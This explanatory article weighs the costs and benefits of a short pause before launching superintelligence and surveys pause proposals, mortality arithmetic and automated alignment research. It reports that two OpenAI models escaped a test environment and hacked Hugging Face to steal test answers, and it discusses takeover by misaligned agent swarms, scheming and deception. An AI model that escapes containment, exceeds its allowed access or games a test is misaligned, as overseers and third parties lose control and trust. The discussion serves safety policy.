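# A short pause before superintelligence: what it would buy, what it would cost and what it would need to achieve

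## What a short pause before superintelligence would be

A short pause before superintelligence is a deliberate delay, of a few weeks to a few years, before the builders of a superintelligent AI system put it to full use. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People who favour the delay want the builders to use the time to find out whether the system is safe, and to fix it if it is not. Opponents answer that people the system could have saved would die during each month of waiting, or that waiting lets a less careful rival deploy a superintelligence first. Others think a few months is far too little time to make a superintelligence safe.

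Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an earlier milestone than superintelligence. It means AI that matches capable humans across nearly all intellectual work. There is no agreed boundary between the two. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) does not define either term precisely in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the working paper that makes the case for a short pause, because his argument does not depend on the exact boundary.

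Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and society intend, including when nobody is watching it. A misaligned system can look well behaved for a long time. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the fault may not show until the system gets more autonomy or capability. This is the worry behind the pause. The maker of an ordinary product can fix a defect after launch, but if a misaligned superintelligence is launched, there may be nobody left who can fix it.

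Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, including AI research, before or without a public release. A model can do harm even if it is never released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them an unreleased research prototype, had escaped from an internal test environment onto the open internet and broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

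Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, and it comes in degrees. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the range in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). The mild end consists of routine tasks that models have done for years, such as writing code to filter data. The reverse extreme is a chain in which each model builds its successor while no human intervenes or understands what is happening.

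### Four proposals, and where they came from

People describe four different proposals as pauses and often confuse them. In a short pause at the end of development, companies carry on until they have a system capable enough to matter, then hold back its full use. An immediate halt would stop them from building more capable models now. Pacing means the work continues more slowly. A ban would forbid superintelligence until somebody has shown that it is safe.

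The first proposal to reach the public was for an immediate halt. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the halt to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. The request was narrower than its reputation suggests, since the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market.

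Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the early signers, and the institute eventually counted 31,810 signers. Development continued anyway, and by July 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.6.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a six-month pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks the models of 2026, however, are worth studying.

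An immediate halt still has serious advocates, though those at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treat it as a first step. Lifland, who writes for the group, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious. Governments would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models (the most capable of their day) as the simplest of four options for the US government. The pause would also cover models that companies don't release.

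In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had previously called for a halt of some months, called for a prohibition with no end date. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces the new statement in full. It says nobody should develop superintelligence until most scientists agree that this can be done safely and that the result will be controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. The signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and the political opponents Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The institute's website later showed 134,015 signatures. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He has a point, since the statement would allow development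 once its conditions were met. But scientific consensus and public consent could take a very long time to reach, and until then the effect on companies developing superintelligence would be much the same as a ban.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calling for nations to ban advanced AI worldwide, along with the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that the treaty they propose would have no time limit, although they seem to want superintelligence built eventually.

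Bostrom's February 2026 paper opens with a reply to them. His phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" means moving quickly towards AGI, then being ready to slow down for the last stretch before full deployment. He puts the pause there because researchers could then study the real system, whereas earlier they could only guess from its predecessors. In many of the cases he models, the best pause lasts months or a few years. He writes that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy measure, and he lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could make matters worse.

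The next public letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from inside the industry and did not call for a pause. On the day of its launch, 28 July, it had 1,134 signatures from employees of AI companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives a count of 1,324 a few days later. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

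The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". No company or country wants to slow down alone, and they have no way to slow down together. So the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down that summer. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

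*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects some evidence on how much weight the letter should carry. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies. In one early tally, the signers included 546 people at Anthropic (just under 10% of the staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and its laboratory DeepMind (1.9%). They are a small minority of employees but include a remarkably large share of the senior scientists. The post also reprints a review by Soares, who credits the signatories with admitting that society might need to buy time but thinks they badly understated the danger. Soares doubts that security measures or oversight, two of the things the time is meant for, would contain a superintelligence that was improving itself.

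Company leaders have since turned the option into plans. Amodei's September essay defines pacing as a speed at which companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and outside evaluators confirm that they have. Training continues under this approach. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He asks lawmakers for measures including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones.

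On the same day, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want a ceiling on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want laboratories to agree on such limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

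The four proposals overlap in practice. The AI Futures Project counts a temporary pause as one way of pacing. Amodei's waiting period is in effect a small pause after every new model, though it applies to only one use of that model. Proposals for a pause also differ in which work would stop, when it would stop and what would restart it. Bostrom would delay full deployment of a finished system until waiting longer would do more harm than good. The 2023 signatories wanted to stop the largest training runs immediately, for at least six months. The 2025 signatories would prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists and the public agreed to it.

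### Where AI stands in December 2026

All this was fairly abstract in 2023, but it no longer is. AI now surpasses people in one field after another and does much of the work of building its own successors. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase. Amodei dates a drastic acceleration to roughly that summer and attributes it mainly to AI's growing role in AI research. Models cannot yet build their successors without people, but he thinks they may be able to before long. Work on safety is behind. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents as misaligned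 as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and more capable, could take over much of the internet. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic has delayed a training run, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

### The argument in outline

The case for a short pause depends on whether the reduction in risk outweighs the harm done by waiting. Let p be the catastrophe probability, the chance that launching the system kills everyone or nearly everyone. Waiting lowers p if people use the time to make the system safer or to learn how dangerous it is. But about 170,000 people die every day, by Bostrom's figure, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might learn to cure, and the world stays exposed to its other dangers during the pause. He compares humanity to a patient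 with severe heart disease considering a risky operation, who may find a better surgeon by waiting a year but may die before then.

The builders should therefore wait as long as another month of delay prevents more expected harm than it causes, and launch once it no longer does. Suppose that p is 20% and that safety work removes half of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting lowers p by ten percentage points, the second by five and the third by two and a half, while the harm caused by each year of delay stays roughly the same. Eventually another year would cause more harm than it prevents, so this reasoning tends to favor a temporary pause.

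Different numbers lead to different proposals. If p starts out tiny, the builders should launch at once. If p is close to 100% and safety work barely lowers it, they should not launch at all, which is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Much of the disagreement between the milder camps is about the rate of safety progress, meaning the share of the remaining risk that a year's work removes. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower development before the risk becomes very small. Bostrom also makes a moral choice by counting only the interests of people now alive. Someone who also counts the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent from existing has reason to wait longer.

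The comparison also assumes that somebody controls the launch date, and nobody fully does. A developer that pauses alone can stay ahead only if the pause is shorter than its lead over the next developer, and Bostrom put the leads of early 2026 at a few months. People in the industry recognize this problem. Altman told reporters in July that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and the employees who signed that month's letter acknowledged that no single laboratory was in a position to slow down alone. A longer pause requires competitors to stop too, in China as well as in California. That takes an agreement or a law, and an institution that can verify that everyone has stopped and is willing to let them start again when the time comes.

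## What each month of delay costs

A pause would do harm even if every developer in the world observed it. It would mean more deaths and longer exposure to other dangers, it would hold back incomes, and it might unsettle investors. Deaths are the easiest of these harms to count.

### Deaths, and the cut in risk that would offset them

At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 15.5 million people die every three months. Suppose a safe superintelligence would end all death on the day it launched, an assumption that strongly favors speed. Those 15.5 million people would then die because of a three-month pause. But launching immediately has a probability p of killing everyone alive, roughly 8.3 billion people, so each percentage point of p amounts to 83 million expected deaths. The pause therefore saves lives in expectation only if it lowers p by more than about 0.2 percentage points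 (15.5 million divided by 83 million).

| Length of pause | Deaths during the pause | Cut in p needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 5.2 million | 0.06 percentage points |
| Three months | 15.5 million | 0.19 percentage points |
| Six months | 31 million | 0.37 percentage points |
| One year | 62 million | 0.75 percentage points |

Strictly, the required reduction in risk is slightly smaller, because some of the people who die during the pause would have died in a failed launch anyway. Let N be the population, D the deaths during the pause, and p and p′ the probabilities of catastrophe if we launch now or after the pause. Expected deaths are pN if we launch now and D + p′(N − D) if we wait. The two are equal when p − p′ = (D/N)(1 − p′). If p′ is 20%, a three-month pause breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.15 percentage points. Counting future generations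 would make the required reduction much smaller still.

Bostrom's models overstate how many people would die during a short delay. He assumes that everyone has the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years of life. Among 8.3 billion people, that means more than 200 million deaths in the first year, compared with 62 million based on his own figure for daily deaths. Most people die late in life, so a constant rate counts many deaths too early. This makes the first few months of delay look more than three times as deadly as they would be, though it matters less for a delay of several decades.

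Counting lives also gives the death of a 90-year-old the same weight as the death of a child, which would be about right if ageing ended. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would give everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so about 1,400 more years on average. With a smaller benefit, a pause would not need to reduce risk as much to be worthwhile. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, somebody who died during the pause would lose about 20 years, while a catastrophe would take about 60 from the average person, the 40 they could already expect and the 20 they stood to gain. Measured in years of life, a three-month pause would then break even if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points.

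These are small numbers next to the risks under discussion. If p is 20%, a three-month pause is worth the delay if it removes at least a hundredth of the danger. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks the case for well-designed restraint is strong even after counting the benefits that people now alive would have to wait for. Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity. He says that some opponents of restraint admit there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only by slowing down, and that their plan for those scenarios amounts to dying. This is a good argument for having the option to pause, but whether to use it still depends on how much risk a pause would remove.

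### Cures would take time, but a pause could still delay them

New cures would take time to reach everybody, but in Bostrom's models mortality drops to its new level as soon as a launch succeeds. He himself doubts that AI just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because many new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then need more time to reach people around the world. A superintelligence's treatments would face the same obstacles.

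Doctors normally test a new drug for dangerous side effects in a small group of people first. Larger trials then establish the dose and compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Regulators study the results, manufacturers build or convert factories, and health services find the staff and money to deliver the drug. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days in January 2020, but even in an emergency, American regulators did not authorize it until December. A year later, most people in the poorest countries had still not had a dose of any Covid-19 vaccine. A superintelligence might propose drugs that fail far less often and design better factories. But a trial of an anti-ageing treatment has to last long enough for the untreated group to age, unless researchers find an early sign of success that they trust.

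Even if nobody would have received a cure during a three-month pause, the pause would still lead to many deaths if the whole process that produces cures starts at launch. Suppose that after a launch, deaths would fall steadily over ten years from 170,000 a day to 17,000. A three-month pause moves the entire decline three months later. The additional deaths equal 91 days multiplied by the 153,000 daily deaths that the cures eventually prevent, or about 14 million. The length of the decline affects who dies because of the pause, and when, but does not by itself change the total, which would be the same if the decline took two years or thirty.

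Each month of delay would also do less harm if superintelligence brought a smaller benefit. If it could prevent only half of all deaths, the harm would halve. Work that continued during the pause would reduce the harm too. Hospitals could expand their capacity for trials, regulators could prepare faster procedures, and manufacturers could build plants before they knew exactly what to make in them. If trial capacity was going to be the bottleneck, a three-month pause might delay the cures by only a few weeks. Bostrom also mentions specialized uses of AGI that would not require full deployment. For example, the builders could keep a system contained and have it work on drug candidates while they checked it. This would save some of the lost time, but they would be relying on a system they did not yet trust.

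People could also keep using existing models in offices and hospitals during a pause on training or deploying more capable systems. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a company pause in which staff move from frontier research to alignment and to products, where many would work on making current models more useful. Current models seem to have many uses that people haven't yet taken up. The investor Cahn (2026), in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, reports that AI has become very good at hardware engineering and can design chips, and thinks the wider market may take a while to notice.

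Businesses can adopt a released model within weeks, so existing AI could go on raising incomes throughout a short pause. The loss of life from a pause is harder to make up. Bostrom thinks AI short of superintelligence would probably have little immediate effect on death rates, because most people who die today die of age-related and other medical conditions.

### Lost income and longer exposure to danger

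Nobody knows how fast an economy with superintelligence would grow, but the effect of a delay is easy to calculate for any assumed growth rate. If a launch would raise world growth from 3% a year to 20%, spending the three months of the pause at the lower rate would leave the world a little under 4% poorer at every later date than it would otherwise have been. Comfortable people would find this irritating, but even a few months of rapid growth might matter a great deal to someone who cannot afford enough food or medicine.

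In Bostrom's models, how much better life becomes after launch hardly affects the best launch date once the improvement is large. Making life 1,000 or 10,000 times better than it is today shifts that date little more than a modest improvement does. When the future is attractive enough, the chance of living to see it matters most, and the income lost during a few months of delay is minor compared with the deaths and the risk of catastrophe.

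A larger harm from delay could be a nuclear war or pandemic that destroys civilization while the builders are still testing. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this background risk against the falling risk of a launch. In one example, the launch risk falls by 10% of its value each year, while humanity has a 0.1% chance each year of going extinct from other causes. Waiting another year is then worthwhile until the launch risk is down to about 1%, when a further year would reduce it by only 0.1 percentage points, the same as the background risk. Over three months, the background risk in this example is 0.025%, about an eighth of the share of people who die from ordinary causes in that time.

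But the world may not stay that safe. According to Bostrom, AI just short of AGI could bring new and more lethal bioweapons, vast swarms of autonomous drones, damage to politics and public understanding, and a contest between states tense enough to start a major war. He thinks that if the death rate changes sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, it is more likely to rise than to fall. If those dangers raised the yearly chance of extinction to 1%, the chance over three months would be about 0.25%, and the expected deaths would exceed all the ordinary deaths in the same period.

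This exposure counts against a pause only if the launch would have ended it. A superintelligence might detect new pathogens or help governments avoid a war, but vaccines would still need factories and governments would still have to take the advice. So some of the danger would remain for months or years after a launch. Defenders could also use the pause to protect themselves against the models that already exist, which would be harder if more capable ones kept arriving.

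### Would a pause end the investment boom?

A three-month pause might set AI back by far more than three months if it scared off investors. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that only two forces drive AI progress. One is Moore's law, the decades-long trend towards cheaper computing power, which works slowly. The other is growing investment, which works quickly but depends on momentum, the cost of debt and market sentiment. According to wolajacy, AI's apparently exponential progress disappears once one controls for the amount invested. Investors who had lost confidence would be hard to win back, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period in which funding and interest dry up, leaving only Moore's law to drive progress.

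Even a small chance of this would change the earlier calculation. Suppose a pause had a one-in-ten chance of causing a winter that delayed superintelligence by five years. If superintelligence would end all death, 310 million people, about 3.7% of the population, would die because of that delay. A one-in-ten chance of this adds 0.37 percentage points to the expected loss of life, so a three-month pause would have to lower p by nearly 0.6 points to break even. The extra years wouldn't be a pure loss, since safety researchers could use them if they still had funding.

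Investors were nervous in late 2026. In September, Moneycontrol's *चिप स्टॉक्स क्रैश होंगे* (2026) reported fears that calls from Altman and Musk to slow AI development would push chip and technology shares down, after the main indexes had already fallen. wolajacy points to the market's reaction to the crisis over Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Cahn writes that in a rally built on momentum, each buyer relies on the next to push the price up, and prices fall fast once the buyers run out.

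Cahn, though, blames the crash not on a pause but on investors realising that spending on data centres and chips was unsustainable, with too many circular deals. If the boom was going to falter anyway, a pause would be responsible for only part of the damage. He also saw capabilities jump while share prices fell, which suggests that progress can survive a short fall in the stock market. This is weak evidence about a long winter, since much of the spending behind those capabilities came before the crash.

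A gentler slowdown might help the AI boom last. Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, reports a Wall Street veteran's opinion that current constraints are "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". A full halt to frontier work would test investors' patience much more.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, written a few weeks before wolajacy's post, Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that a stopped AI industry would stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares people with this fear to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if the technology is so valuable, people won't forget about it. This seems right about the very long run, but it applies less to a gap of five years, which would need only a few years of expensive credit and cautious investors.

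How much a pause would frighten investors also depends on what stops and when. In Irving's version, the company keeps its staff and works on its products, so it would still have something to sell. It also resumes training if its pause does not persuade others to stop, which should limit how long investors have to wait. More importantly, wolajacy objects to a pause now, when companies still have to raise the money for systems they have not built. Bostrom's pause would come after the builders had a system ready to deploy. They would already have spent most of the money, and they would own what might be the most valuable product in history. Their backers seem unlikely to abandon it over a three-month delay. The threat of an AI winter is therefore a serious objection to an immediate halt, but a much weaker one to a short pause at the end.

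### Who would bear the cost

Old and sick people have the most to lose from a delay. If the launch risk, p, falls by a tenth each year, as Binder assumes, then a man in his mid-eighties who cares only about his own survival should want the launch to go ahead once p is down to about 50%. Waiting another year would lower p by five percentage points, but he has roughly a 10% chance of dying within that year, and so an equal five-point risk of missing a launch that would have saved him. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country who also cares only about their own survival has only about a 0.07% chance of dying within a year, and should prefer to wait until p is below 1%.

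According to Bostrom, poor people have their own reasons to want superintelligence launched quickly. Someone whose life is hard loses less if the launch goes wrong and gains more if it goes well. Bostrom also argues that although people in poor countries are younger on average, they have fewer years left to wait because their life expectancy is lower.

He also argues for speed from prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. If policymakers give extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor, the best launch date is earlier than if they weigh everyone's interests equally. The old and the sick also have a stronger claim because they cannot wait for better odds.

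How long a wait is acceptable depends on what makes a person badly off. Bostrom discusses a view he calls the "full cup", which holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it is no great benefit. Anyone who accepts this view should favour the young, who have not yet had their 70 years and would lose them in a catastrophe, and should therefore accept a significantly longer wait. Bostrom thinks the view appeals to people because old age today brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites research by Tsevat, Dawson, Wu and colleagues (1998) on hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Many very old people evidently value the time they have left, but this does not settle how much risk society should impose on children to give the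 old more time.

People might not choose what a calculation of their interests recommends. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey, so this is a guess, but a plausible one. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. On that view, the poor and the sick should have a say in the risk that others propose to take on their behalf.

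The argument from poverty also depends on the gains reaching the poor. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country, and the people who take part in a successful launch, might benefit more than others, but his paper sets that question aside. Combination drugs turned HIV into a manageable disease in rich countries from 1996, while most Africans who needed them waited a decade or more. If a cure for ageing spread in the same way, bringing it to poor countries three months sooner would save as many lives there as launching three months sooner, with no increase in p. If the owners of a superintelligence kept the benefits for themselves, the poor would have taken the risk without benefiting.

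Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing medicine, whether from narrower AI or ordinary research, could justify a much longer wait, even if it did not exist yet. He imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. A 50-year delay would then carry five years of ordinary risk and 45 years at a tenth of it, the equivalent of nine and a half years at today's death rates. He gives no probability for such a breakthrough, saying only that it is more plausible if AGI is still decades away. People who expect the breakthrough soon should consider a long delay less harmful, but the first few months would do almost as much harm as they would without it, because patients dying now would still die before the medicine reached them.

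## How much safety each month of delay might buy

If p is 20%, safety researchers need to remove only about a hundredth of the danger to make a three-month pause worthwhile. In Bostrom's main model of a late pause, they remove more than a quarter of it in that time, provided the pause comes after AGI exists. He thinks safety work goes fastest once researchers can work with the real system, and much of the case for pausing late depends on whether he is right.

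### The safety windfall

Before AGI exists, nobody knows which algorithms and architectures it will use, or which safety methods will still work on it. Once it exists, researchers can run it in a closed environment, look for failures while slowly raising its capabilities, and build oversight into the system. They can also have it help with the research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

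He expects the burst to fade because researchers will try the most promising ideas first. He divides the time after AGI into four stages. Progress is very fast for some weeks or months, then fast for about a year. For several years after that, it is about as fast as before AGI, since researchers still benefit from having the real system but have already solved the easy problems. In the last stage, progress is very slow and comes from fundamental research or new kinds of architecture.

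Each stage has a yearly rate of safety progress, g, and spending t years in a stage multiplies p by (1 − g)^t. Bostrom writes this as p(t) = p₀e^(−R(t)), where R(t) is the sum of −ln(1 − g) times the years spent in each stage. The very fast stage has a rate of 70% a year but lasts only 0.3 years, so it multiplies p by 0.3^0.3, or about 0.7, removing about 30% of the danger. The table applies Bostrom's rates to a system that starts with a p of 20%.

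| Stage | Length | Yearly rate | p at the end of the stage | Cut in p in the stage's first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast | 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% | 1.9 percentage points |
| Fast | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% | 0.33 points |
| Moderate | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 8.1% or 6.2% | 0.04 or 0.09 points |
| Very slow | No end | 2% | Halves every 34 years | 0.01 points |

The first month after AGI lowers the risk, p, by about thirty times the 0.06 percentage points that would offset a month's deaths. Bostrom assumes that work before AGI reduces the risk by 5% or 10% of its current level each year, so a month of that work would lower the same 20% risk by only 0.09 to 0.17 percentage points. A month of work with the finished system would then be worth between 11 and 22 months of work before AGI.

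Bostrom assumed these rates, which nobody can measure before the system exists. He gives the very fast and fast stages the same lengths and rates in all eight scenarios of this model, varying only the time until AGI and the rate of moderate progress, so his results don't show what would happen if the windfall were smaller. The 3.6 months of the very fast stage would remove only a tenth of the danger at a rate of 30% a year, compared with half at 90%.

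A pause could still be worthwhile with a much smaller windfall. Carlsmith estimates that a further year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misalignment by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on whether the aim is to offset ordinary deaths or only the other threats to civilization. He thinks researchers could quite easily make that much progress for some years, though perhaps not for decades. Cutting the risk by 5% a year would be enough at first if p were 20%, since it would remove a full percentage point in the first year. If p were 5%, the same rate would remove only a quarter of a point, less than the 0.75 points needed to offset a year's deaths. So the windfall matters most to people who already think the system is fairly safe.

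### What researchers could learn from the finished system

Some failures may not show up in weaker models at all. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) points out that researchers have no tests for failures that are new at the frontier, or that seemed too minor in earlier models to be worth testing for. For example, researchers cannot observe what a model would do in the third week of a project if it loses track of the project after an hour. This supports Bostrom's view that time with the finished system is worth more than time before it.

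But the finished system may not be very new to researchers. Bostrom uses a single launch date to keep his model simple, and he accepts that superintelligence might arrive through many small advances and deployments. If the final system came two months after a very similar one, researchers would already have found many of its faults in the earlier model. Some fixes carry over too. Chen and colleagues found that training methods developed on small models still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also suggest training a model to predict the next generation's failures from the record of earlier generations. If such forecasts were accurate, researchers could do more of the safety work before AGI and leave less for a pause at the end.

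Researchers also need the system to stay the same while they study it. In a passage reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the economist Samuel Hammond argues that companies have until now needed months to build each model, and that researchers have used those months to probe the previous one, design tests and develop alignment techniques. Once AI research is fully automated, Hammond expects an advance as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, which took OpenAI months, at least every 24 hours. He may be wrong about the speed, but if progress came close to it, researchers would finish studying a model long after the company had replaced it, and they would get little of the windfall unless somebody stopped the replacements.

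### Letting AI do the safety research

A finished system could also do alignment research itself. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of researchers now limits this work, because there are far more promising ideas than people to pursue them. If a few months of a superintelligence's work were worth decades of human work, a short pause could achieve a great deal.

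Existing models already do some of this research well. Wen and colleagues gave AI agents the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. People will face a similar problem when they supervise an AI smarter than they are. Nine agents worked in parallel, and the researchers measured the gap in performance between the strong model and one trained on correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents closed 97% of that gap on a set of chat data after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

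Chen and colleagues tried a wider range of problems, choosing ten alignment failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the failure out of a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters). Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks whose test questions the agents never saw. The agents shared their findings and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

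The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved the model's behaviour on another benchmark the agents had not known about. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method for one of seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help them.

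The contest somewhat favored the agents. The researchers submitted an idea without seeing it tried, while the agents could learn from each result. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. It is still good evidence that AI agents can work through many safety ideas quickly and cheaply when they can use a benchmark to see which ones work.

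Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to what builders might do during a pause. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions, and the best brought the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. The best solution used about 2,400 training examples, at least a hundred times fewer than published alignment training for open models uses. However, the score covers only the ten failures studied, and Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. Builders who used today's models to align a superintelligence would face a much wider gap in capability.

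### Why AI labour does not replace time

There would be little need to pause for months if AI systems could do years of safety research in an afternoon, but Carlsmith argues that the time available matters even if AIs do all of the work. Experiments take time to run, and somebody has to decide which results to trust. He still considers automated alignment research very important, and he thinks human researchers are too scarce and too slow.

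Chen and colleagues' agents could learn quickly because each experiment was short. Five agents made roughly 150 attempts in 48 hours, which amounts to 30 rounds of about an hour and a half each. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when a system works on its own for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. If each round took three days, the same 30 rounds would fill a three-month pause. More computers would let the agents try more ideas in each round, but the agents would still need the results of one round before planning the next. For this reason Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

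Faster thinking helps less as experiments take up a larger share of a project's time. Suppose a safety project takes a year, with eight months of reading, planning and programming and four months of training runs and tests. An AI that did the reading, planning and programming instantly would still need four months to finish. Better forecasts of which experiments are worth running could shorten those four months, and Chen and colleagues propose training models to make such forecasts.

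Safety researchers also need computing power, and they compete for it with everyone else in the company. They should make more progress in a month with half of the company's chips than in a month with a fiftieth. A pause on capability research would free a lot of chips, but the company might prefer to use them to serve customers. Mowshowitz likes the idea of legally requiring companies to devote a minimum amount of computing power to alignment and safety, though he sees obvious problems in defining what counts.

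Human judgement may be the hardest limit to remove. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark to determine which methods worked in their experiments, but no benchmark can establish how a future system will behave once it is powerful enough to escape human control. According to Chen and colleagues, Aleksandr Bowkis and others argue that automated research can be dangerous on questions like this, because people who misjudge the work will let its errors through. Carlsmith's *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* argues that such work is difficult to evaluate even when the AI is trying to help, then considers scheming, in which a system only pretends to cooperate. Carlsmith also thinks automated researchers could do a huge amount of work on better ways to evaluate research and detect scheming, so their work might gradually loosen this limit.

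Models are still poor judges of safety research. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models prefer the same research proposals as experienced safety researchers. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher who felt strongly confident had rated one at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, only narrowly better than chance, and no other model was clearly better than chance.

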